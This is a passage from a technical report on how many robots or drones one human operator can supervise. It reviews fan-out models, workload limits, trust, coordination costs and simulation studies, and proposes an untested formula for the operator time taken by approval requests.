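Some overloaded operators ignored one or more of their four drones, much as overloaded operators in the maze experiments had ignored some of their robots. Others tried to keep all four going. Cummings and Mitchell describe one operator who concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to run all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six. Ignoring some drones seems to have been the better response, though these are only two cases.

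The experiment's main weakness is that only three people used each level of support, so one confused participant could make a whole level look bad. The overall difference in scores between levels was only marginally significant (p = 0.076), and the researchers chose the active level for further tests after seeing its unusual results. Their explanation of its failure is plausible because they watched people misuse the button, but the failure may be specific to this display. The comparison between quiet and busy sessions is more reliable, since all 12 people did both.

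### Attacks on friendly targets

During the sessions, intelligence messages removed some targets from the attack list. Each message appeared in red in the chat box with a sound. An operator who missed a message or failed to act on it could destroy a removed target, which the researchers treated as equivalent to firing on civilians or friendly forces.

In their summary, Mitchell and colleagues report that management by exception gave the best performance on several measures, but also more attacks on friendly targets. The counts support the second finding less clearly. Operators wrongly destroyed eight targets in all, seven of them in the busier session, and the effect of workload was significant. Each participant had roughly three chances to make the mistake in the busier session, so the seven errors came from about 36 chances. Operators made the most errors at the manual level, and more at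 the super active level than at the passive and active levels, but the differences between levels were far from significant (p = 0.878).

Mitchell and colleagues suggest different causes at the two worst levels. At the manual level, operators coped with the workload by scanning the displays in a fixed routine. The scanning became largely automatic, and concentrating on keeping it up made them more prone to attack the wrong targets. At the super active level, operators left the attacks to the software without checking them against the latest list, even though the researchers rated their understanding of the current situation the highest.

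Operators did correctly cancel an arming or firing action 13 times, but they used the veto box for only five of these. They often deleted the target from the drone's plan instead, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues took this as a sign that operators understood the problem and were not just clicking on boxes. There were too few errors to show whether management by exception is more dangerous than the manual level. The experiment does show that people can miss or fail to act on a message even when it comes with a sound, which is a concern for any system that relies on approval requests.

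### The 70% ceiling

The original fan-out equation also assumes that the operator never pauses. Ten factory robots that each need 1 minute of attention in every 10 keep the operator busy 100% of the time. According to Cummings and Mitchell, several studies show that performance drops significantly when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. The factory operator would reach that level with seven robots.

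They cite three works for the figure: a queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload by Schmidt (1978), a book on models of human-machine interaction by Rouse (1983), and an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain (2007). In the experiment, 42 US Navy personnel used a simulator to monitor 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance, and their situation awareness also suffered. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with a similar decline among air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They proposed 70% utilisation as the threshold for predicting a significant decline in performance.

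There is good evidence that performance falls under a heavy load, but not that the decline begins at exactly 70%. Three team sizes can show only roughly where it begins. Extra missiles also give the operator more to monitor and remember, so busy time may not be the only cause. In queueing theory, average waits lengthen smoothly as utilisation rises, and ever more steeply near 100%, with no sudden change at 70%.

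Utilisation is also hard to measure. Cummings and Mitchell include perceiving and thinking in busy time, as well as acting, but software mostly records clicks and cursor movements. If one study counts the time an operator spends studying a display and another does not, their 70% figures describe different workloads. Operators can also perform poorly at workloads well below the ceiling. In MAUVE, most of the waiting occurred while the operator was inactive, so more spare time would not necessarily have helped.

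Still, a percentage has an advantage over a vehicle count, which depends heavily on the task. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a study with experienced operators, found that one person could monitor the health and status of up to 15 drones but could manage the missions and payloads of no more than three. Judging a proposed goal change is closer to managing a mission. For a designer, 70% is a reasonable planning limit as long as tests with real operators follow, but it is not a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe workloads.

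### Simulating the operator and the vehicles

An equation that uses average times cannot show what happens when several vehicles need help just before a deadline. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, used a simulation instead, built from logs of people supervising vehicles. It has four inputs:

- how a vehicle's state changes while the operator attends to it
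- how its state changes while the operator neglects it
- how long the operator takes between one interaction and the next, including time spent just watching
- which vehicle the operator chooses

The researchers distinguished 22 vehicle states, such as "waiting for a destination" or "carrying an object along a known path". For each input, the simulation draws a sample from the logs, favouring samples recorded in similar states and at about the same point in the mission. Each sample *x* has a weight *w*(*x*) based on this similarity, and the probability of drawing it is *w*(*x*) divided by the sum of the weights of all the samples.

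The simulation first draws a switching time, during which every vehicle carries on without help. It then chooses a vehicle and draws an interaction from the logs, while the other vehicles carry on. When the interaction ends, the simulation draws a new sequence of unattended behaviour for that vehicle. The cycle repeats until the mission is over. The outputs are the team's results, averaged over 5,000 runs. The simulation needs no separate term for waits because they arise whenever a vehicle needs help and the simulated operator is busy or chooses another.

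Crandall and colleagues tested the method on a game in which simulated vehicles had eight minutes to collect objects from a building before it blew up. Operators scored a point for each object and lost one for each vehicle still inside at the end. To pick up an object, they had to find a US city on a map, a substitute for identifying something in a camera image. Sixty-four people each played with teams of two, four, six and eight vehicles. A quarter had no decision support. Another quarter had software that suggested two possible cities and was right 70% to 75% of the time. For a third group, idle vehicles chose their own destinations and set off after 15 seconds unless the operator overruled them, so operators managed some goal changes by exception. The last group had both aids.

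Collections rose with team size up to six vehicles, but teams of eight did not collect significantly more than teams of six. Larger teams also tended to lose more vehicles. Among operators without support, the average score peaked with four to six vehicles. The project's final report, also titled *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008), attributes part of the decline to operators' poor judgment of what they could handle. Operators with eight vehicles sent too many into the building late in the game, then rushed to get them out in the last minute. They could have left the surplus vehicles outside, as some did.

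The researchers built the model from the games without support and used it to predict the results of the other three groups. To predict the effect of the city suggestions, they shortened the relevant interactions by about five seconds, the average time the suggestions had saved in a separate test. To predict the effect of vehicles choosing their own destinations, they edited the records of neglected vehicles so that idle ones set off after 15 seconds. They also scaled the predictions to correct for the model's errors in reproducing the original games.

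Of the 24 predictions (objects collected and vehicles lost, for three groups and four team sizes), 22 fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the observed averages. One miss was the number of vehicles lost by two-vehicle teams that chose their own destinations. The model predicted fewer losses than without support, but the observed losses were higher. Crandall and colleagues suggest that operators may have trusted the vehicles too much, which the model does not represent, but they had no evidence for this. The other miss was the number of objects collected by four-vehicle teams with both aids. For the group with both aids, the model predicted too many objects collected and too few vehicles lost at every team size.

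This is a good result for a model built without data from the new systems in use. But each group had only 16 people, so the intervals were fairly wide, and a prediction could fall inside one and still be somewhat inaccurate. The model was useful for comparing designs. It predicted, for example, that letting vehicles choose their own destinations would raise the score by 4% with two vehicles and by 23% with eight.

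The model's predictions were less accurate when the researchers changed how operators chose the next vehicle. Crandall and Cummings used the model to work out a better order for serving eight vehicles, then tested that order with 12 people. In one version of the game, the computer chose the next vehicle according to this order, although the operator could reject its choice. People collected significantly fewer objects than the model predicted, partly because each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer than in the games the model was based on. Operators apparently needed the extra time to work out the situation of a vehicle they had not chosen themselves. With the longer times entered, the predictions fell within the confidence intervals. The recommended order did not improve scores compared with letting people choose.

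Cummings and Mitchell suspected that reorienting to a new vehicle burdened operators, but could not separate it from the rest of the interaction in their logs. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, later found a hint of this burden. Ten pilots each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones and rerouted some of them around closed airspace. How long a pilot took to send a drone its first new route helped predict whether the pilot's ratings of mental demand, effort, time pressure and frustration would be high or low. The predictions were right 64% to 76% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. However, the measured time also included planning the route and dictating it to a researcher, who entered the commands because pandemic rules kept the pilots away from the controls.

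A designer planning a team of robots that ask for approval would face the same difficulty as Crandall and Cummings. The simulation would need realistic review times to predict how many robots one operator could handle, and those times may depend on how requests reach the operator.

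## Trust, coordination and other reasons fan-out is overestimated

The operator decides when to go back to a robot, and often goes back long before it needs help. The fan-out equation leaves this out, treating neglect time as dependent only on the robot and its task. Olsen and Wood's activity time allows for it, but combines the robot's ability and the operator's habits in one figure. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins and colleagues split neglect time into how long the robot can manage alone and how long the operator thinks it can.

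### Too little trust and too much

The robot's own ability sets an upper bound on fan-out. If a robot can work alone for 10 minutes, the operator can spend at most 10 minutes on other robots before the first one stops. If each interaction takes 1 minute, the basic equation gives a fan-out of 10/1 + 1 = 11.

Suppose the operator doubts the robot and returns to it every 3 minutes. If each visit takes a minute, fan-out falls to 3/1 + 1 = 4. The loss is smaller if the operator only glances at the robot and finds it working. With three glances of 15 seconds during the 10 minutes and a full interaction at the end, each robot takes 1.75 minutes in every 11, so the operator can supervise six robots.

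Too much trust also leaves fewer robots at work. An operator who expects the same robot to work alone for 15 minutes will leave it idle for the last five. In a team of 11, each robot would then work for 11 minutes in every 16, counting the one-minute interaction as work. Only seven or eight robots would be working at any moment, although the operator would have nothing to do for almost a third of the time.

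These figures come from the basic equation, but they agree with the main result of Perkins and colleagues that actual fan-out falls further below its upper bound as the gap widens between the operator's estimate of the robot's ability and its true ability. A better robot may therefore bring no benefit at first. If an upgrade lets the robot work alone for 20 minutes, the upper bound rises from 11 to 21, but an operator who still returns every 3 minutes can supervise only four robots.

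Operators sometimes have good reason to check on a robot early. An operator may know that the robot can run for 10 minutes and still check on it after three, because it is near a stairwell or because a survivor may be in the next room. Some of the gap between potential and actual fan-out comes from this caution, and a designer who closed the gap completely might make the team less safe.

### Measuring what the operator believes

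To test the new model, researchers need to measure the operator's belief separately from the robot's ability. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two simulations built to compare models of fan-out. Both are escape rooms in which a player directs a team of robots to find keys and open a series of locks before time runs out.

In the first version, the simple robots travel in a straight line to wherever the player sends them, and load or unload a key when told to. The time a robot can work alone is therefore easy to calculate from its distance, its speed and the time it needs to handle a key. While dealing with a robot, the player estimates how long it will keep going. The player can't watch the whole team continuously. The overview map shows projected paths and countdown timers, both based on the player's own estimates. Every second, the software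 counts the active robots, and this count is the measured fan-out.

The second version is less predictable. The robots find their way around walls and other robots that the player does not control, and they accept a queue of tasks, such as searching a room for a key of a certain colour and taking it to a door. If the player interrupts a robot, nobody knows exactly how long it would have kept working. The software estimates this by adding the time the robot had already worked to the time its remaining path would take with nothing in the way. Perkins and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may need correcting if heavy traffic often forces the robots to change route.

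In the *Fan-Out Revisited* study, the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out, as Perkins and colleagues had predicted, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) confirmed the improvement in a new setting, where the surroundings, the robots' behaviour and the interactions all added uncertainty. The study also corrected all the models for measurement error. The new model remained bounded, whereas the earlier ones have no upper bound. The fullest account is Perkins's doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), which covers three successive experiments. In all three, the new model predicted measured fan-out significantly better than the older ones.

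The direction of the error is believable because it matches what Olsen and Wood saw twenty years earlier. The size of the improvement is harder to generalise. The new model ought to fit better because it uses a measurement of the operator's behaviour that the older models lack. The first escape room may help it further, because a player who sees a countdown based on a personal estimate will probably return to the robot when it reaches zero. Operators without a timer may forget the robot or go back early. The software also counts any activity as effective, so a robot carrying the wrong key adds as much to fan-out as one carrying the right key. All of these results come from one research group.

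The model is most useful to a designer for distinguishing two problems with different solutions. If the operator leaves robots alone for nearly as long as they can work unattended, only better robots or shorter interactions will raise fan-out. If the operator keeps returning early, showing the operator how long each robot is likely to work unattended may be enough.

### Commanding robots in groups

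The earlier models also assume that the operator deals with one robot at a time. But an operator could command several at once, much as a strategy game player sends off a dozen units with one click. Perkins extended the new model to cover group commands and found that large teams needed them. But these commands made it harder to see what each robot was doing (observability) and to influence it individually (directability).

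These losses are hard to avoid. Suppose each factory robot runs for an average of 9 minutes before needing help, and a one-minute command serves a group of four. If all four always needed help at the same moment, the operator could run ten groups, or 40 robots. But robots tend to need help at different times. If each one needs it at random, the first of the four will need it after 2.25 minutes on average. An operator who responded every time would manage 2.25/1 + 1 = 3.25 groups, or 13 robots, only three more than with individual commands. To get near 40, the operator has to leave a stuck robot waiting until its group's next turn.

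Whether that is acceptable depends on the job. One stuck robot out of four delays a survey of an empty field, but in the factory it might be the one next to the survivor. An operator who approved goal changes for a whole group would face the same trade-off.

Two of the six pilots in the main *FleetScape* study suggested grouping drones by the building they were inspecting, so that a pilot could monitor and control each group as a unit. *FleetScape* supports the idea but warns that it is difficult to group drones without considering each one's state. A drone with a low battery, for example, needs a different command from its neighbours.

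### The cost of switching

How the designer measured interaction time determines whether a fan-out estimate includes the time for context switching. A measurement made with one robot leaves that time out, because the operator never has to switch.

If each robot needs 1 minute of the operator's attention in every 10, one operator can supervise ten robots. If the operator takes another 15 seconds to reorient at each visit, the limit drops to eight. The effect is much larger when interactions are short. Adding a single 15-second reorientation to each run would cut the estimate in *Reverse to Advance* from 117 robots per operator to 68.

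Switching between tasks increases errors as well as delays, according to 2016 work by Wang and others cited in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). After an error, the robot may need help sooner, which shortens its neglect time and adds another switch.

The time needed to reorient also multiplies the effect of mistrust. An operator who checks a robot three times before it needs anything has to reorient each time, and reorienting may take up most of a short glance. More capable robots don't necessarily solve the problem, because a longer neglect time may make the switch longer too. A robot left alone for an hour has probably done more that the operator needs to catch up on than one left for five minutes.

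Some recent methods still ignore switching time. Fleet-DAgger directs a few human supervisors to the robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks, and uses their corrections to improve the software that all the robots share. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) points out that it assumes supervisors can switch between robots immediately and leaves out network delays. Such a method could still choose the right robots to help, but an estimate of how many supervisors they need would be too low if it made the same assumptions.

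### Robots that depend on each other

Fan-out also assumes that each additional robot adds a fixed amount of work. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* describes Lewis's classification of multi-robot systems, in which fan-out fits only the class where demand on the operator grows in proportion to the number of robots. In another class, the operator has to coordinate robots that must work closely together, and demand grows faster than the number of robots.

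Researchers in Pittsburgh extended the neglect-tolerance model to measure this extra demand. In the original model, the operator is free to do anything else while a robot works alone. In theirs, part of that time goes to controlling other robots so that they stay in step with the first one. They call this part occupied time (OT) and the rest free time (FT). Coordination demand is the occupied share of the neglect time:

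coordination demand = OT/NT = 1 − FT/NT

It ranges from 0, when the robots are independent, to 1, when coordination takes up all of the operator's time between interactions.

Suppose two factory robots are carrying a beam. The first needs 1 minute of attention and then runs for 9, but the operator spends 3 of those 9 minutes coordinating the second robot with it. Coordination demand is therefore 3/9, or one third. The pair takes 4 minutes of attention in every 10, so the operator has time for two such pairs, or four robots, with 2 minutes left over. The basic equation, using the first robot's neglect and interaction times, gives ten robots.

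The researchers tested the measure by having 14 people use two simulated robots to push a box along a hallway. In one session, participants steered each robot directly. In another, they could also set waypoints and let the robots drive to them. Participants did a matching task whenever they could, to measure their free time. With direct steering, nobody did any of the matching task, because the box stopped as soon as the operator neglected both robots. Coordination demand was therefore 1 for everyone. It was lower with waypoints, because an operator could set both robots moving and look away.

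This is an extreme case, chosen because two robots pushing one box can't work separately. Robots that search different rooms need much less coordination, though the operator still has to stop them from searching the same room twice. A goal change can suddenly increase the need for coordination. When the robot in sector four leaves to investigate the heat, the operator has to add its unsearched rooms to another robot's route.

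### Robots of different kinds

A third session of the box experiment replaced one of the robots with a less capable three-wheeled model. The mismatched pair took significantly more of the operator's attention than the identical pair. The robots pushed unevenly, and to correct for this, some operators gave the faster robot shorter paths, while others gave both the same path and then had to attend to the slower one as it fell behind.

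In a mixed team, unlike a team of identical robots, fan-out depends on which robots the designer adds, and they may be useful only in combination. In the Pittsburgh group's second experiment, nineteen people searched simulated damaged buildings with three "explorers", which could map but had no cameras, and three "inspectors", which had cameras but could not map. To record a victim, the operator had to get an inspector to see the person in an area that an explorer had already mapped.

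Measuring neglect time was difficult because robots of the same kind were interchangeable. An operator might use one inspector constantly and forget another, and the forgotten one would appear to have a very long neglect time. The researchers therefore measured each kind of robot as a whole. They divided the total number of interactions with that kind by the number with its most-used robot, which gave the equivalent number of evenly used robots. If an operator attends to three inspectors 10, 10 and 1 times, they count as 21/10 = 2.1 robots. This correction makes sense for any fan-out experiment, since a robot the operator has abandoned shouldn't count as supervised.

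In one of the search's three versions, the explorers' scanners reached 20 metres. In the other two they reached 5 metres, and in one of those each explorer automatically followed an inspector. With short-range scanners, automatic following significantly reduced the time people spent controlling robots. It also helped people find slightly more victims, although that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The independence assumption wrongly ignores the attention an operator spends coordinating robots, and robots that coordinate among themselves relieve the operator of some of that work.

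With longer-range scanners, people explored more of the building and found more victims, but the explorers' coordination demand rose. The researchers had predicted this rise, because an explorer with a longer range maps a larger area and the operator then has to direct the inspectors more often to cover it. A designer who considered only the operator's attention would have preferred the shorter-range scanner, even though people found fewer victims with it.

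Coordination demand also did not predict how many victims people found. The researchers attributed this to strategy, such as the choice of areas to search, which the measure doesn't capture. A low score can also result from neglecting robots. In one typical record, coordination demand was only 0.185 for explorers and 0.06 for inspectors because the operator had attended to some of the six robots and ignored others. The measure is useful for diagnosing what went wrong in a session, but a low score alone doesn't show that a team is easy to run.

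### When more robots still help

Some evidence suggests that fan-out can be too low. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds, using mathematics and simulation, that the largest team an operator can manage is always at least as big as fan-out. The difference depends on how much interaction and neglect times vary, and on the order in which the operator serves the robots.

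This is consistent with the other findings, which measure something different. Suppose the factory robots still average 9 minutes of neglect and 1 of interaction, but both times vary at random (following an exponential distribution, the usual assumption in queueing theory). With ten robots, sometimes several need help at once and sometimes none do. The operator is idle about 17% of the time, and an average of only 7.5 robots are working alone, whereas the basic equation implies nine. Adding five robots would fill most of the idle time and raise that average to 8.8. A team of 15 therefore gets more done than a team of ten, but an average of 6.2 of its robots are waiting for the operator or getting help.

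Fan-out therefore overestimates how many robots in a team of that size will be working, and may underestimate how many are worth having. The larger team makes sense if idle robots cost little and do no harm, but it makes much less sense for aircraft, which use up their batteries while they wait.

The *FleetScape* study shows the same conflict with real pilots. The researchers estimated a fan-out of 10.6 from times measured in simulation. Six experienced pilots then inspected five simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones, for 7 minutes each time. Each drone covered an average of 39.6 inspection points in the fleet of 5, 38.2 in the fleet of 10 and 32.1 in the fleet of 15. The fleets covered about 198, 382 and 482 points in total, so the fleet of 15 did considerably more work than the fleet of 10. The buildings had only 532 points, so some of the drop in output per drone may have come from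 running out of points to inspect.

Pilots kept track of the drones less well in larger fleets, which is a safety concern. The researchers paused the simulation three times in each session and asked the pilots about the state of the drones, such as how many had stopped and why. The average score was 0.86 out of 1 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. There were only six pilots and their scores varied widely, so the exact figures don't mean much, but most of the decline came before the fleet reached its estimated fan-out. With larger fleets, pilots generally stopped improving the drones' routes and dealt only with problems. One pilot said that five drones would be comfortable in the real world and ten would be pushing it.

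The paper treats 10.6 drones as an upper bound and 5 to 10 as the practical range. The estimate would probably be lower for real flights, because delays and poor video would lengthen interactions and the drones would need help more often.

### Is one ratio the right question?

Some researchers doubt that the number of robots per operator is worth estimating at all, given how many corrections the estimate needs. In *Provocation*, Hancock, Mouloua and colleagues (2007) observed that a single drone still needed a team of people to launch, control, recover and maintain it, while designers hoped for four drones per operator in the near term and perhaps hundreds eventually. Hancock and colleagues preferred a ratio of one to one and predicted that the pressure for higher ratios would lead to conflicting sensory input, overloaded decision-making and confused responses.

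One operator per robot is too strict as a general rule. The pilots in *FleetScape* each ran five drones and stayed well aware of all of them, although the inspection was routine and simulated. The prediction that operators would be overloaded has held up better, since the pilots' awareness fell with ten drones. But overload at some ratio is a reason to find out where it begins, so it still makes sense to ask how many robots one operator can supervise.

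A stronger objection is that the limit varies widely with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour, which is why *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) calls it impractical to define a universal number of robots that one person can manage. The team may also change size during a mission as robots fail or join. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* gives limits of 15 drones for monitoring and three for managing missions, and a manager who was given either number without being told the task could make a serious staffing mistake.

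Researchers in that programme, including Hancock's co-author Tal Oron-Gilad, gradually moved from asking how many systems one operator can control to asking how to distribute missions among operators and systems. *Teams* describes a similar position, in which the right question is how many people are needed to manage a fixed number of robots efficiently when those people can hand robots over to one another. A team's capacity may not be a multiple of one person's. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found signs that operators who coordinate have spare capacity that a single-operator estimate would miss.

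Crandall and Cummings want to keep assessing the individual operator, but with several measures instead of one. A single ratio can't show whether a team is struggling because the robots perform poorly, because interactions take too long or because the operator attends to the wrong robot. Their simulation of people supervising vehicles treated these causes separately, so it could predict the effect of changing one of them. However, a designer needs detailed logs of operators at work, which don't exist for a new design.

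Fan-out is easier to defend as a way to evaluate interfaces, the more modest purpose for which Olsen and Goodrich introduced it. *Teams* calls it "only a designer guideline". If the estimates for two interfaces are both 40% too high, they still show which interface is better. They would also take far less work than a full simulation.

This works only if the error is about the same for both interfaces, and trust can make it differ. Suppose a robot can work alone for 10 minutes. Interface A needs 1 minute per interaction and displays the robot's progress clearly, so operators leave it alone for 8 minutes. Interface B needs only 30 seconds, but it shows so little of the robot's progress that operators go back after 3 minutes. Using the 10 minutes the robot can work alone, the estimated fan-out is 11 for A and 21 for B. Using the times operators actually leave it alone, A supports nine robots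 and B only seven, so following the guideline would have meant choosing the wrong interface.

A designer can avoid this mistake by testing both interfaces with operators running a whole team of robots and recording how long they actually leave each robot alone. Fan-out measured this way is a reasonable basis for choosing between interfaces for the same task. A staffing plan requires other information too, including how long robots can safely wait and what happens when several need the operator at once.

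## How approval requests use up the operator's attention

The published fan-out formulas have no separate term for approval requests. The formula below adds one, but it is this report's own extension and no experiment has tested it. It counts approvals and routine interactions against the same total of operator time, since the same person handles both.

### Adding approvals to the budget

Each robot already takes a share of the operator's time for routine interactions, equal to IT/(IT + NT). Suppose it also sends *a* approval requests per hour, and the operator needs a time *s* to review each one. With *s* in hours, the requests take a further share *a·s*. The largest team the operator can supervise is then:

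maximum robots = U / (IT/(IT + NT) + *a·s*), rounded down

U is the highest utilisation the designer will accept. It is 1 if the operator never pauses, and 0.7 under the 70% planning limit.

The factory robots need 1 minute of attention after every 9 minutes of work, so their routine demand is 0.1 and the operator can supervise ten. If each robot also asks to change its goal six times an hour and each review takes 40 seconds, each robot's requests take 240 seconds an hour, or 0.067 of the operator's time. Total demand rises to 0.167 per robot, and the limit falls to six robots, or four at 70% utilisation. If a review takes 120 seconds, the limit is three robots, or two at 70%.

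| Requests per robot per hour | Review time | Demand per robot | Limit at 100% | Limit at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.100 | 10 | 7 |
| 6 | 40 s | 0.167 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 120 s | 0.167 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 40 s | 0.233 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 120 s | 0.300 | 3 | 2 |

Nine requests an hour, at 40 seconds each, would take as much of the operator's time as everything else the robot needs. Two long reviews an hour take as much time on average as six short ones, but a long review keeps other robots waiting longer.

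The formula assumes identical robots whose request rate and review time stay the same as the team grows. Like the basic fan-out equation, it gives an upper bound because it leaves out the time robots spend waiting.

### Requests that stop the robot

A blocking request uses the robot's time as well as the operator's. Six 40-second reviews an hour stop each factory robot for 4 minutes, plus the time it spends waiting for the operator to start each one.

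Blocking requests also end the robot's period of neglect early. Suppose a robot's routine needs and its requests both arise at random, the needs after an average of 9 minutes of work and the requests after an average of 10. Together they cause 1/9 + 1/10 = 0.211 interruptions per minute, so the robot needs someone after 4.7 minutes on average. (If its routine needs always arose after exactly 9 minutes, the average would be 5.9 minutes.) The operator therefore has to return to each robot about twice as often as without requests, and reorient each time.

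A designer can easily count the same approval request twice, once as a shorter neglect time and again as review time. Timing robots that already ask for approval gives a neglect time of 4.7 minutes, not 9. With a 1-minute interaction, the attention demand is then 0.174. Adding 0.067 for approvals raises the total to 0.241 and gives a limit of four robots instead of six.

The designer can calculate demand correctly in two ways. One is to keep the routine neglect time of 9 minutes and add *a·s*. The other is to use a neglect time of 4.7 minutes with the average length of all interactions, routine and approval together, and not add *a·s*. That average is about 50 seconds, so the demand is 0.151 and the limit is again six robots. This demand is slightly lower than the 0.167 from the first method because a stopped robot sends no new requests. One request per 10 minutes of work therefore comes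 to about five per hour of elapsed time.

The formula can also count one event twice. A robot that stops at an unmapped stairwell and asks to explore it interrupts the operator once, but it can be counted as both a stuck robot and a request. The formula also overstates the load if an operator who is already looking at a robot handles its next routine need on the same visit.

### What sets the request rate

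The companies that run driverless vehicles are best placed to know how often machines ask people for decisions, but they don't publish the figures. When US senator Edward Markey asked seven of them in February 2026 how often their remote staff step in, all seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office. The trucking company Aurora (2026), for example, replied only that the frequency varies. A designer therefore has to estimate the rate from what causes a robot to ask.

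One cause is how much the software checks, since goal-reasoning software with more expectations finds more discrepancies. Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019), in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, describe several kinds, including:

- immediate expectations: the effects of the last action and the conditions the next one needs
- state expectations: everything the software predicts about the state of the world
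- informed expectations: the accumulated effects of the agent's own actions
- goal regression expectations: only the conditions that the rest of the plan needs in order to reach the goal

A vehicle that checks the whole predicted state will register unexpected mud as a discrepancy, even if the mud is nowhere near its path. Informed expectations avoid this false alarm. Immediate expectations can be too narrow because they cover only the agent's latest action. An agent using them won't detect that an opponent has switched off a beacon it switched on earlier.

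In the factory, a narrower check would produce fewer requests but could miss the survivor. The warm wall is outside sector four and doesn't stop the robot from mapping the sector's rooms, so a robot that checked only what its plan needed would finish the map without asking about the heat. Of the four kinds of expectations, only state expectations would flag the wall. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that determining when a discrepancy requires no new goal is an open problem.

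Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila, in *Goal Reasoning with Goldilocks and Regression Expectations in Nondeterministic Domains*, tested this trade-off in a toy world. An agent had to build a tower of ten blocks while an arsonist set blocks on fire, and each attempt to stack a block had an even chance of knocking the tower over. Agents with immediate or goal regression expectations finished quickly but failed almost every time, because they did not notice when the tower fell. A combination of informed and regression expectations, called Goldilocks, never failed. It also let blocks burn for far less time than informed expectations alone, because the agent knew which blocks it would need and put those fires out at once.

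The Goldilocks agent registers a discrepancy only when more than half of the possible endings of its plan have become unreachable. In a robot that needs approval, lowering that threshold would produce earlier warnings and more requests. Designers can also choose what to check for each action. In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026), they write the most important expected effects into each action's definition, and the software compares only those effects with what happened. The request rate therefore depends partly on design decisions made before the robot is deployed.

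False alarms can make up most of the requests, because harmless anomalies are common. Suppose a robot passes 60 warm objects an hour, of which one is a person and the rest are pipes and motors. If the software recognises the person but also flags 10% of the other objects, it sends about seven requests an hour, six of them false. Cutting that 10% to 5% would reduce the total to about four, but the operator would still have to review every request to find the real one.

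Some false alarms may be unavoidable. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2011) studies agents that infer from their teammates' behaviour whether the team still agrees on a plan. It proves that no scheme of the kind it considers can catch every failure without raising false alarms. The proof doesn't cover heat sensors, but a search team faces a similar choice, and would probably accept many false alarms to avoid missing a survivor.

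Robots can send fewer alerts if they judge better when to ask. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) compared fixed rules with a learned policy for deciding when exploring robots should alert their operator. Under the fixed rules, a robot sent an alert if it moved less than 4 centimetres in more than 12 seconds, or if it explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned policy, trained on 134 simulated missions, took account of whether the robot was likely to make progress by itself and whether human help had led to progress in similar situations. Compared with the fixed rules, it sent fewer unnecessary alerts, reduced the operator's workload and made exploration more efficient.

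These robots were asking for help with navigation. A robot that needs approval to change its goal can skip fewer requests, because it must ask even when the operator has nothing useful to add. It can ask less often only by being more selective about which goals it proposes.

The request rate also depends on how predictable the surroundings are. A robot that might go all day without a surprise in a tidy warehouse could meet one in every room of a damaged building. The robotaxi company Waymo told the senator in its letter that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing. A rate measured at a quiet test site is therefore likely to underestimate the rate in an emergency.

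### What sets the review time

Review time covers regaining context, judging the robot's reasons and checking what approval would do to the rest of the team.

Measurements from remote driving give some idea of how long it takes to regain context. Newcastle University (2024) reported on a study of remote drivers who had been reading when an automated vehicle needed them. They reacted 5.3 seconds later on average, and their decisions took 4.2 seconds longer. Adding 5.3 seconds to every 40-second review would reduce the factory limit from six robots to five, because six robots already fill all of the operator's time. The delay might be longer for an operator who had been working on another robot's problem, because that is harder to put aside than reading.

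Whole interventions take much longer. In *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004) studied how often operators had to intervene in arid and wooded terrain, and how long they needed to understand the situation. Another study by the same researchers, cited in Nickerson and Skiena's *Attention and Communication* (2005), found that the average intervention in remote driving took 161 seconds. Nickerson and Skiena caution against generalising from one study and accept that better interfaces might shorten the time, but they doubt that an operator could take over one vehicle for so long and still monitor the others.

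At the other extreme, Waymo gives no exact figure but says the average time from a car's request to the delivery of advice is "a matter of seconds", including the time a person takes to review the request and respond. Little of that is network delay, which has a one-way median of about 0.15 seconds to staff in the United States and 0.25 seconds to staff abroad. The average covers tasks as simple as checking whether a car is clean, as well as suggesting a path round an obstacle.

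The number of robots one operator can supervise depends heavily on how long each request takes. If each robot made six requests an hour and also needed 10% of the operator's time for routine work, as in the factory, a 10-second review would allow eight robots, or six if the operator were busy at most 70% of the time. If each request took 161 seconds, the limit would be two robots, or one at 70%.

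A goal change in the factory probably falls between these extremes. The operator doesn't have to drive the robot out of trouble, which removes much of the work in a remote-driving intervention. But the operator may have to reassign the work of the rest of the fleet, while Waymo's staff usually only answer a question about one car and its immediate surroundings.

Reviews also take longer in larger teams, because the operator must check the effects on more robots. Suppose a review takes 20 seconds plus 5 seconds for each other robot whose work the change might affect. A review then takes 40 seconds in a team of five, and the formula gives a limit of six robots. With six robots, however, each review takes 45 seconds and the operator would have to be busy 105% of the time, so the limit is actually five. Designers should therefore time reviews in a team of the size they intend to run, as they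 should with routine interactions.

### Why more autonomous robots may ask more often

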